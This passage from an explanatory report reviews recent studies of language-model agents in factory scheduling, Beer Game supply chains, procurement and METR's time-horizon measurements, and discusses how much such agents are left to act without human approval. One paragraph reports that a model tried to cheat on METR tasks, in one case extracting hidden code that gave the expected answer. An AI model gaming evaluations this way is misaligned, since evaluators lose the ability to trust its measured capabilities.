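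RACE-Sched starts looking for a new rule at fixed intervals, or when performance falls too far below its recent best. The language model receives a summary of recent events and the current rule, along with older rules that worked in factories of similar size, and writes a candidate. RACE-Sched then runs the current rule and the candidate through the same simulated cases. It replaces the current rule only if the candidate runs without errors and improves the result by a set margin, and the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

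The three-job example can illustrate such a change. The rule "earliest due time first" produces the order B-A-C, with 5 hours of tardiness. A candidate rule could add each job's processing time to its due time and start with the lowest sum. The sums are 9 for A, 7 for B and 8 for C, so this rule produces B-C-A, with 4 hours of tardiness, the lowest possible. But the new rule isn't better in general. If one job takes 4 hours and is due at hour 4, and another takes 1 hour and is due at hour 5, the old rule finishes both on time and the new one makes the longer job an hour late. The choice of simulated cases therefore matters a great deal, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that building a representative set takes engineering work.

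In their measurements, the active rule made a decision in less than 0.1 milliseconds, while an update took 77 to 114 seconds on average, depending on the model and the benchmark. An update therefore took roughly one to two million times as long as a decision. On a line that dispatches one job per second, the old rule would make about 80 to 110 more decisions before a replacement was ready. Many factories are much slower. In a shop where each operation takes an hour, a planner could wait two minutes for a language model, or for an exact solver, without losing anything.

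Cao and colleagues compared RACE-Sched with policies trained by reinforcement learning and with two other ways of using a language model. In one, the model picks each job directly. In the other, ReflecSched, it gets guidance from simulations. The table shows the percentage by which the average schedule exceeded the best known length. All the language-model results use the same small model, Qwen3-8B.

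| Benchmark | Best reinforcement-learning policy | Model picks each job | ReflecSched | RACE-Sched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated problems, small | 12.0 | 11.1 | **8.7** | 9.5 |
| Generated problems, normal size | 9.8 | 10.2 | 7.4 | **5.3** |
| Adapted classical problems | 17.5 | 29.6 | 15.9 | **6.4** |
| Simulated semiconductor equipment | 11.0 | 15.8 | **9.6** | 11.1 |

The gains are large on two benchmarks. On the small problems, ReflecSched did better, and on the semiconductor problems, RACE-Sched matched the best trained policy. RACE-Sched's results also depend on the underlying language model. On the small problems, they ranged from 5.0 to 10.7%, and with Qwen3-14B, RACE-Sched did worse than letting the same model pick each job.

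The benchmarks ran the two processes in sequence so that others could reproduce the results. The scores may therefore leave out some of the performance lost by using an outdated rule while the language model prepares a new one. When Cao and colleagues simulated the failure of a critical workstation, RACE-Sched adapted its rule and finished at time 29.6, compared with 35.0 for a version that kept its original rule. They caution that the system may respond late to a new kind of disruption, since it may need several rounds to find a rule that passes.

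RACE-Sched chooses among rules by their predicted results, but its action space does not let it acquire resources. The candidate code runs with a restricted set of functions and can only score operations that are ready to start, so it can't book a second machine.

### Running the machines

In the studies so far, the language model outputs a program, a plan or a rule. Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, connected agents directly to the machine functions. The researchers, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, simulated a small demonstration factory with six modules around a hexagonal conveyor belt. The factory makes plates with up to five wooden blocks. One module dispenses plates, two insert blocks, and the others inspect the product, remove blocks from faulty plates and deliver the finished ones.

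Each function, such as moving a plate or inserting a block, is a tool that an agent can call through the Model Context Protocol. Before every call to the language model, the software adds a current description of the factory, including where each plate is, and hides the tools that cannot work at that moment. For example, an agent cannot try to inspect a plate that is still on the belt, because the inspection tool does not appear in its list.

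Köhle and colleagues compared three designs, all running on Gemma 4, an open model with about 31 billion parameters. In the orchestrator design, a central agent controls the belt and gives tasks to a specialist agent at each module. In the peer-to-peer design, the module agents write to each other without a coordinator. In the third design, a single agent has all the tools. The researchers ran each design ten times on each of nine challenges, and the table shows how often it completed the order.

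| Challenge | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five single-order tasks, including a refill and a defective block | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two orders at the same time | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| All blocks in one assembly module are defective | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| An assembly module signals success but inserts nothing | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| The belt signals success but does not move the plate | 100% | 50% | 40% |
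| Average of all nine challenges | 87% | 93% | 93% |

Six of the nine challenges contain no hidden fault, which inflates the averages. On the three with a hidden fault, the orchestrator succeeded in 63% of runs and the other two designs in 80%. With ten runs per challenge, the difference between 40% and 50% is one run.

No design was best at everything. When all the blocks in one module were defective, the orchestrator usually kept sending the plate back and forth between assembly and inspection without trying the other assembly module. Its two successful runs took more than 250 tool calls each, while an agent that knew about the defect could have finished in 18. When the belt was faulty, the orchestrator always found a way around it. Köhle and colleagues attribute this to its view of the whole transport network and its narrower task. The single agent had to keep track of assembly, inspection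 and transport in one long conversation, and often got stuck repeating the same move. In the peer-to-peer design, the agents had to pass information about the belt from one to another.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not isolate them. The designs also had different instructions. The orchestrator's prompt specified which module handles which type of block, and this could have made it less likely to switch modules.

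The study also has no conventional control program as a baseline. Köhle and colleagues acknowledge that such programs handle fixed production sequences reliably, so on the routine orders a language model adds little except that nobody has to program the sequence. Even the fastest design, the single agent, averaged 163 seconds per order, and most orders need around 20 machine actions. The argument for agents therefore depends mostly on how they handle the hidden faults, which a programmer would have to anticipate one by one.

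### Is fault diagnosis a kind of planning?

Köhle and colleagues call the agents' handling of these faults emergent, meaning that nobody had written instructions for it. In the challenge with the defective blocks, the single agent switched to the other assembly module in all ten runs. In one run it wrote "maybe I should try the other assembly module", in case the first was producing defective blocks.

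Noticing a fault involves some prediction, because the agent needs an expectation of what should have happened, such as the plate arriving at the next module. The description of the factory helps the agent compare that expectation with what did happen. When the researchers removed the description, the single agent's success rate fell from 40% to 20% with the faulty belt, and from 100% to 90% with each of the two assembly faults. These differences are one or two runs each, but success fell in all three cases.

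Still, an agent could get most of the same results without diagnosing the fault, simply by trying another module whenever something keeps failing. The study counted completed orders, not correct diagnoses, and switching modules solves the problem whether the blocks are defective or the module inserts nothing. With the defective blocks, the single agent needed between 23 and 77 tool calls, so in some runs it probably made many attempts before it found something that worked.

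An experimenter could adapt the earlier test, in which the familiar move is sometimes wrong, for scheduling agents. Suppose an attempt at the first module takes 5 minutes and succeeds with probability q, while the second module takes 8 minutes and always succeeds. Repeating the first module until it succeeds takes 5/q minutes on average. After a failure, the agent should therefore try the first module again if q is 0.9 (about 5.6 minutes) but switch to the second if q is 0.5 (10 minutes). An agent that always tries something else after a failure would switch in both cases, even if it knew q.

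Even an agent that passed this test would be planning only for one order, a few minutes ahead, with a fixed list of machine functions. In the refill challenge, an assembly module runs out of a type of block, and the agent has to use one of those functions to request more, then wait for an operator to confirm. All three designs did so in every run. Getting the blocks is an instrumental subgoal, but the designers provided a tool for it, so the result gives little reason to expect that the agents would look for resources by other means.

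### What a person still approves

Some agents have already controlled physical equipment. Köhle and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who put an agent in charge of each machine on a physical shop floor and had the agents negotiate in ordinary language over which machine should take a job. They also cite Hofmann and colleagues (2026), who showed that language models can operate real machines by calling the machines' functions as tools. Plant managers who relied on agents for daily output would also need to know how the agents cope with noisy sensors and delayed messages, which Köhle and colleagues say their simulation left out.

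The studies differ widely in how much they leave to people. In the simulated block factory, an operator confirms refills, and otherwise the agents act on their own. For real plants, Köhle and colleagues suggest that agents could instead work out the sequence of machine actions in simulation, and an engineer could review the finished program before it runs. This would make the agents' work easier to check, but it would give up the main advantage found in their experiment, because a fixed program cannot respond to unforeseen faults.

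For APEX, Grumbach and Görlitz propose that a planner approve each schedule and that the system then check whether factory conditions have changed since the agent prepared it. They have not yet built the connection that would send approved schedules to the shop floor. They recommend starting with "shadow operation", in which the system plans alongside the existing process without controlling anything, and moving to supervised use later.

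RACE-Sched has no human approval step. A rule that passes the simulated tests goes straight into use, and the system records its reasons so that people can inspect them. Adding an approval step would be difficult at the speed Cao and colleagues designed the system for. If it worked on new rules without a break and needed 100 seconds for each, it would produce 288 candidates in an eight-hour shift. Fewer would pass the tests, but a production manager could hardly examine even a tenth of them carefully. Grumbach and Görlitz's suggestion for model changes in general may be more practical. The company would approve a range of adjustments in advance, and a person would review only those outside it.

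## How reliably do agents run procurement and supply chains?

In the simulated block factory, an agent could check within minutes whether a module had inserted its block. An agent that buys goods may wait weeks for a delivery, and by then other companies have reacted to its order. Researchers have mostly used the Beer Game, a 1960s simulation still used in management courses, to study how language models cope with this delay.

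### The Beer Game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain that supplies beer to customers. Each week, every player fills the orders it has received and decides how many cases to order from the next player up the chain. In this version, a case in stock costs 0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs 1.00. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, which is 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. The players all aim to keep the whole chain's costs low, but they can't talk to each other.

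That single rise in demand is enough to make orders swing widely. Suppose each player tries to keep three weeks' worth of the latest demand in stock or on order. While customers buy 4 cases a week, the retailer's target is 12 cases. When they buy 8, its target rises to 24, so it orders 8 cases to replace what it sold and 12 more to reach the new target. The wholesaler follows the same rule and sees its own demand jump from 4 cases to 20. Its target rises from 12 to 60, so it orders 20 + 48 = 68 cases. A week later the retailer orders only 8 cases, and the wholesaler, which now has far too much beer on the way, orders nothing.

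Customers bought 4 more cases a week, but the distributor received orders for 4 cases, then 68, then none. This is the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely the closer they get to the factory. Human players often make it worse by forgetting beer they have ordered but not yet received.

### How well did the agents do on average?

Long and colleagues gave each of the four roles to a language-model agent and ran each setup 30 times. For comparison, they used the results of 12 groups at Georgia Tech, with more than 100 students in total. In the best setup, a small Qwen model played under a spending cap and received the current customer demand each week from a central program. It averaged a cost of 652 over 20 weeks, 80% below the student average of 3,207. (The paper's text calls this model Qwen-3 4B, while its table of 20-week results lists Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.)

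The student average covers 11 runs with costs from 695.5 to 8,784.5, after the researchers excluded one run that cost 208,920. Four bad games raised the average, and the median cost was only 1,735. The best agents still averaged slightly less than the best student run. GPT-5 mini, without a cap or extra information, averaged 2,142, a third below the student average, but seven of the 11 student runs cost less than that.

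Replacing GPT-4o mini with the more capable GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. Two other models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases. Every model with published results did better when given current customer demand, but the more advanced models did worse with five weeks of history and an analysis of it than with the current figure alone.

The wording of the objective also affected costs. Long and colleagues replaced "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimize a weighted average of backlog and holding costs, which reduced GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. In their results, the same change raised costs by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for the Qwen model, although they call the effect on advanced models negligible. A company that tunes its instructions on one model may therefore need to retest them after an upgrade.

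Long and colleagues tested reliability with a 25-week game. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation of the costs divided by their mean. The figures for the spending cap are calculated from the percentage reductions that Long and colleagues report.

| Agents | Mean cost | Worst of 30 runs | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
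| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average, although the demand, instructions and starting stock were the same every time. The students' costs varied even more, from 1,582.5 to 14,755 across the six usable 25-week runs. But different students played in those runs, and a company can keep a planner who does well, while it has no way to pick a good run of GPT-5 mini in advance.

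### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect compares orders across the weeks of one game. Long and colleagues define "agent bullwhip" by comparing orders across repeated runs of the same game. If q is the order that level k of the chain places in week t, the ratio

Ψₖ(t) = variance of q at level k across runs ÷ variance of q at level k − 1 across runs

measures how much less consistent the agents become one step up the chain. Agent bullwhip occurs when this ratio is above 1. It also occurs when the variance at a single level grows from one week to the next.

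In four invented runs, the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases in week 15, the wholesaler 4, 8, 8 and 12, and the distributor 0, 8, 8 and 16. The average order is 8 at every level, so a manager who looked only at averages would see no difference. The variances, however, are 0.5, 8 and 32. The ratio of each variance to the one before it is 16 for the wholesaler and 4 for the distributor, a 64-fold increase from retailer to distributor.

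In the real runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders barely varied, while the distributor's and the factory's varied widely, and increasingly so as the weeks passed. The same pattern appeared when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so the variation must have started with the agents rather than with changes in demand.

A simplified mathematical chain helps to explain why small differences grow. Each player forecasts demand by moving its old forecast a fraction λ of the way toward the latest order. It aims to have θ times that forecast in stock or on order, but misses the target by a random error with variance σ². If it orders three cases too many one week, it orders three too few the next, so the retailer's orders have a variance of 2σ² even when demand is constant. Each further step multiplies the variance it receives by at least

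Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

and adds that player's own errors. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If σ² is 1 for every player, the variance is 2 for the retailer and at least 7.2 for the wholesaler, 20.7 for the distributor and 55.9 for the factory. Real players can't place negative orders, as this model allows, so the numbers are only illustrative.

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and 100 answers for every order, but the orders still varied widely between runs. They conclude that the model has no stable ordering policy. It overreacts to backlogs or neglects beer in transit, and taking more samples only repeats the same faulty reasoning.

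This explains the high costs better than it explains the variation, because an agent that made the same mistake every time would place the same orders in every run. Close votes may explain the rest. If half the answers are 8 cases and half are 20, a vote among 100 can go either way, and the chain then amplifies the 12-case difference. Voting also doesn't reduce the amplification. In the simplified chain, halving σ² halves the variance at every level, but the factory's orders still vary about 28 times as much as the retailer's.

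### A spending cap and further training

The cap limited each agent's orders to a fixed budget. An agent that ran out of beer could no longer place an enormous order that its supplier would mistake for a rise in demand. In the 20-week game, costs fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for the Qwen model. In the longer game, where overordering had more time to spread, the cap cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%.

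This guardrail costs little and works with models that a company can't retrain, but it is hard to set without knowing future demand. Long and colleagues limited spending to twice total customer demand, which they knew in advance. In the standard game, customers buy 184 cases over 25 weeks. A hospital can't know next winter's demand for gloves so exactly. If demand tripled in an epidemic, a cap based on twice the normal amount would stop the agent from buying what the wards needed.

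The other remedy was reinforcement learning with a method called group relative policy optimization. The model plays a group of complete games, and the training program compares the costs that followed each order. Suppose the distributor's costs from week 10 onward are 300, 400 and 500 in three games. The program subtracts each cost from the average and divides by the standard deviation, about 82, so the three week-10 orders score +1.2, 0 and −1.2. Training then makes the model more likely to place the first order in that situation and less likely to place the third.

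The trained Qwen-3 4B was much steadier. Its average cost fell by 40%, and its worst run was cheaper than an average run before training. No order reached 100 cases, even without a spending cap. The training games used random demand and the test used the standard jump from 4 to 8, so the model hadn't just learned one sequence of orders. Long and colleagues say this suggests that much of the instability comes from a lack of specialized training and isn't an unavoidable result of randomness in language models.

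Training a separate model for each position on that position's own costs did worse than no training. Long and colleagues attribute this to the lack of feedback from the whole system, but their best results with a single shared model also came from scoring each agent on its own later costs. The clearer difference is that the shared model was trained on experience from all four positions instead of just one. To get the same benefit, independent companies might have to pool their experience, which competitors may be reluctant to do.

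### When one agent is better than the others

A real supply chain will probably contain different models, because each company buys its own. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested such mixtures in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, using a Beer Game where weekly demand varied at random between 0 and 8 cases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were the weaker models, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 the stronger ones. Within each model family, they compared teams of four weaker agents, teams of four stronger agents, and teams with a single stronger agent, placed in each position in turn. They ran every setup 32 times, with each run covering 20 simulated weeks.

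When agents did not share information about stock, a single stronger agent at the wholesaler, distributor or factory lowered its own costs but made the whole chain's costs higher than with four weaker agents. It also made orders more variable. A stronger retailer did not make orders more variable, perhaps because only the retailer sees real customer demand, while the others reason from orders that their neighbors have already distorted. Four stronger agents did better than four weaker ones, and did best when all could see stock and backlogs throughout the chain.

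The game used by Jiang and colleagues rewards each player for minimizing its own costs, so the self-interest they attribute to the agents reflects that objective more than any selfish tendency in the models. A company that gave its purchasing agent the same objective could expect similar behavior.

They also found that the agents made a more basic mistake by consistently giving too little weight to beer in transit, as people do. A sensible player treats ten cases in transit much like ten cases in the warehouse, because either will meet future demand. But an agent might, for example, order 5 fewer cases when it has 10 more in stock and only 1 fewer when 10 more are on the way, so it orders much of the same beer twice.

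As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues used a simple formula that sets a stock target from recent demand and subtracts what is already in stock or in transit. The formula produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect, while every team of language models did. They count this against the formula because they want to simulate human behavior. A company that only wants to restock shelves could count it in the formula's favor and have the agent run the formula.

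### Do the same biases appear in simpler tasks?

Because four agents interact in the Beer Game, it is hard to tell how much of the trouble each one causes. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also tested models alone, on a problem in which a seller orders stock once for a single day. Suppose a newspaper costs $3, sells for $12 and is worthless tomorrow. Each copy the seller is short loses $9 of profit, and each unsold copy wastes $3. The best order is therefore large enough to meet demand on 9/(9 + 3) = 75% of days. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 copies, the best order is 75 copies.

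People tend to order too close to average demand, which is 50 here. Zhao and colleagues measure this with an anchor factor α, where

order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand).

An α of 0 gives the best order and an α of 1 gives the average. With the measured values of α, GPT-4.1 would order about 65 copies in the newspaper example, GPT-4o 50 to 52, and DeepSeek-V3 about 41, which means DeepSeek-V3 adjusted in the wrong direction. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring. A prompt that asked for careful reflection reduced Qwen-2.5-72B's α from 0.7 to about 0.25.

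Success on this problem didn't carry over to the supply chain. In the Beer Game, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the strongest bullwhip effect of the five models, with the standard deviation of orders growing 19-fold in one measurement and 29-fold in the other. Sharing information with partners reduced this ratio for Qwen-2.5-72B from 13.8 to 4.5 in one measurement, but the variance still grew about 20-fold. A low ratio alone doesn't prove good planning. GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero with shared information because it had begun to copy its partners' orders.

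The studies disagree about how much shared stock data helps. A 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue found that it reduced the bullwhip effect in human teams but did not remove it. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats that experiment with language models. Jiang and colleagues saw steadier orders in every team. Long and colleagues, who used different models, a different demand pattern and a central program that chose what to share, found little benefit and often a stronger bullwhip effect. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. A buyer would have to test such a system with the model and data it will use.

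### Long sequences of tool calls

Running a supply chain also involves a lot of looking things up. When a customer asks why an order has not arrived, for example, someone has to find the shipments it was split into, check each one and trace the cause of any cancellation. *SupChain-Bench* (Guan, Liu and Cao, 2026) provides a simulated order database for such questions. The hardest questions need more than 30 steps and up to seven different tools. The tools only read data, so the agents can't buy anything or change an order.

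The main comparison was between agents with and without a standard operating procedure, a written list of the steps to follow. With the procedure, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 36% to 85% overall and from 14% to 89% on the longest questions. Most other models gained much less, often because they stopped before finishing. Claude 4 Opus rose from 27% to 35%, and GPT-4o got slightly worse. Part of the benefit comes from the test's design, because Guan and colleagues produced the correct answers by running the same procedure.

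A 30-step lookup is a long task, but it needs little foresight. The distinction between length and foresight also matters for the time horizons published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. These horizons measure how long a task would take a skilled person.

Voting seems to have worked better here than in the Beer Game. Guan and colleagues had a model make five separate attempts without the written procedure, alternating between reasoning and tool calls, and took the most common final answer. Accuracy rose for all nine models they tested this way, from 27% to 76% for Claude 4 Opus and from 12% to 19% for GPT-4.1. Some of the gain may come from the prompting rather than the voting. But there is good reason to expect voting to help more with lookups, because each question has one right answer and a failed attempt leaves the database unchanged for the next one. In the Beer Game,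 the chosen order changes the stock that every later decision depends on.

### What may agents sign or spend?

*Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, while companies are still working out how much authority to give them. There is little public information about how much authority these agents have.

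Pactum (2026), which sells negotiation software, describes an agent inside the customer's purchasing software that checks each request against contract terms, preferred suppliers and approved prices. The agent can correct some errors itself or refer them to a buyer. If it finds something worth negotiating, the buyer can negotiate or leave that to other agents, which can deal with many suppliers at once. Pactum says its agents have the authority to close deals. It promises "enterprise guardrails and oversight" but gives no figure for what an agent may sign or spend. SUEZ UK, a water and waste company, piloted the agent that checks requests, and its head of procurement reported "significant efficiency gains" without giving figures.

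The use of agents in procurement still seems limited. AlixPartners' *The Future Of Procurement* (2026) cites a survey in which about 5% of organizations had AI fully deployed across procurement, while 60% were planning or piloting it. Bain & Company's *The rise of autonomous, intelligent procurement* likewise describes many purchasing teams as unprepared and still running pilots, and warns that greater autonomy exposes unclear accountability. One tool it describes wrote a negotiation script with a target price, which helps a negotiator but doesn't involve authority to sign a contract. Both firms advise companies on such projects and so have an interest in presenting the technology as promising, which makes their reports that its use is limited more credible.

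The cap that worked in the Beer Game experiment applied to an agent's total spending, which suggests limiting the total in practice too. A limit on each contract is weaker, as with the split glove order earlier. At $10,000 per contract, an agent that negotiates with 500 suppliers at once could commit $5 million. A company that tests its agent with one supplier at a time will also not see how the agent's orders affect a whole supply chain.

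### Influence without control

A retailer's order in the Beer Game can change what the factory brews weeks later, so agents with ordinary purchasing tools already affect distant parts of a supply chain. Agent bullwhip is evidence that they often do so without controlling the result. Runs of the untrained models started out identical but became increasingly different. If the models were steering toward a particular state, they should have corrected for disturbances, as a thermostat does, and the runs should have become more alike again.

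This also matters for recognizing instrumental behavior. Overlooking beer already in transit is enough to explain why a distributor suddenly orders far more than it can sell. The order may look like hoarding, but the surplus raises the distributor's costs. The game offers little else to acquire, unlike Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a small simulated business.

Further training made the runs more alike, which could mean that the agents controlled their stock better. A fixed habit could have a similar effect, since an agent that always ordered 8 cases would also be steady once demand had settled at 8. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter could remove 20 cases from the distributor's stock halfway through the game. An agent that always ordered 8 would stay 20 cases short, while one that controlled its stock would order about 20 extra and then return to 8.

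Even the second agent might be controlling only its own warehouse. A harder test would be to tell the retailer's agent that the factory can brew at most 10 cases a week, and that customers will want 30 cases in one week two months from now. An agent that plans for the whole chain should start ordering extra well before that week, because a single large order would arrive too late.

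## Do longer horizons bring planning over states of the world?

People say that an agent has a long horizon if it acts on a state it predicts far ahead, for example by starting to stock up two months before a peak in demand. They also say this of an agent that runs for a long time, or one that finishes a task that would take a person days. An agent can do any one of these things without the others.

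An agent can run for a long time, or complete a long task, without any foresight. It might spend a month answering messages about the bed board, or an afternoon rewriting the roster rules from a detailed specification, a job that would take a person two weeks. A purchasing agent that orders extra gloves in September because it expects a shortage in January does have to predict the distant future, although the order takes only a few seconds. Instrumental convergence arguments depend on such predictions, while the best-known measurements are of task length.

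### What METR's time horizons measure

METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task in its suite, mostly by paying people to do the tasks. It then fits a curve to an agent's success rate at different task lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it predicts 80%.

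METR warns that an agent's time horizon is not how long it can act on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also wouldn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a long task, because many workers could share them. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. This requires a good record of earlier work, but perhaps little planning ahead.

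Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives secondhand figures from a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

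METR needed longer tasks because the best models had reached the limit of the old suite. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026) had already explained in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 4.9 hours, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4.

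The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Cheating also affects the measurements. METR (2026) reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected such attempts more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that specified the expected answer.

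### The gap between 50% and 80%

Few hospitals would let an agent place orders if half of them went wrong, and requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon a great deal. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about 4 hours in early 2026.

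METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two published points would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute, but this is only a rough estimate because the curve may not fit well at such short lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30. A small gain in skill could therefore move a model's 80% horizon from 2 minutes to 30.

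METR's task suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score, not hospital or factory work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when their work is judged as a whole.

Results from real research at AI companies show how large that drop can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on such internal work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favor, and 9 minutes at Google. By his estimate, benchmark trends would predict horizons 33 and 41 times as long,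 respectively. Part of the gap may come from whose time is used to measure task length, but not all of it, because an expert is at most about ten times as fast as the generally skilled people METR uses.

OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, compared with 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Monitoring can last for days, but, as with watching a bed board, each decision may depend only on the latest readings.

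A test across more professions gave lower scores. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news article, describes GDPx, a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis with realistic tasks in 11 fields. Agents had up to eight hours for each task. The best one, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12%, although SemiAnalysis says safety filters lowered its score.

### How errors add up over a long task

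METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. The accumulation of errors explains part of this. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single error spoils the task, its chance of completing 100 independent steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To succeed 80% of the time, it would have to get about 99.78% of its steps right, with less than a quarter as many errors.

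Checking can help more than a modest gain in skill. Suppose the agent checks every step, catches nine errors in ten, and can redo any faulty step it finds. The table shows the result, along with two variations.

| How errors occur over 100 steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1% chance of error at each step, no checking | 37% |
| Checks catch 90% of errors, and the agent can redo all of those steps | 90% |
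| Checks catch 90% of errors, but the agent can redo only half of those steps | 57% |
| One misunderstanding spoils every step in 1% of runs, with no other errors | 99% |

An agent can rewrite a line of code in seconds, but it can't recall gloves that a supplier has already shipped to another hospital. METR's software tasks may therefore give agents more chances to recover from mistakes than purchasing would.

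The last row has the same error rate per step as the first, but its errors all occur in the same few runs. Real agents seem to be somewhere in between. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts can't help with the tasks it always fails. A second check by the same model may not help either, if the model misunderstands the task the same way.

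GPT-5's two horizons also suggest that simple compounding is only part of the explanation. If errors occurred independently at a steady rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. The measured value was 25 minutes, so tasks of the same length probably differ a lot in difficulty.

Errors compound in forecasts too, but an agent that predicts 100 steps ahead can't check its predictions against results until the events happen, whereas one that carries out 100 steps can see the result of each before taking the next. Better checking could therefore lengthen METR's time horizons without improving agents' foresight. However, some distant states are easier to predict than the path to them, so a purchasing agent can expect more flu patients in winter without a day-by-day forecast.

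### A proof that general agents contain world models

Checking each step may be enough for one long task with clear feedback, but an agent that can handle many different long tasks needs more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, such an agent's behavior contains an approximate model of its environment.

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Its goals have several stages, such as reaching one state and then another, or offer a choice between two such sequences. The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent on every goal with up to a certain number of stages. Someone who observes the agent's choices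 for enough goals can then estimate the probability that each action leads to each state.

A purchasing example shows how the proof works. Suppose a supplier delivers each order on time with 70% probability, and an agent will place ten orders. The experimenter picks a number r and lets the agent choose whether to aim for at most r on-time deliveries or more than r. The best choice is "more than r" when r is 6 or lower, and "at most r" when r is 7 or higher. An observer who sees the agent switch at 7 can infer that the supplier's reliability is between about 65% and 74%, although the agent never stated a probability. With 100 orders, a switch at 70 narrows the range to between 69.4% and 70.4%.

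More stages therefore reveal a more accurate model. In the general theorem, the upper bound on the model's error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of stages, and grows as the agent becomes less reliable.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next state. Such an agent just has to know which action is most likely to produce the state it wants. It would choose supplier X over supplier Y whether their chances of delivering on time were 90% and 60% or 40% and 30%. Its choices reveal how it ranks the actions, but Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from those choices.

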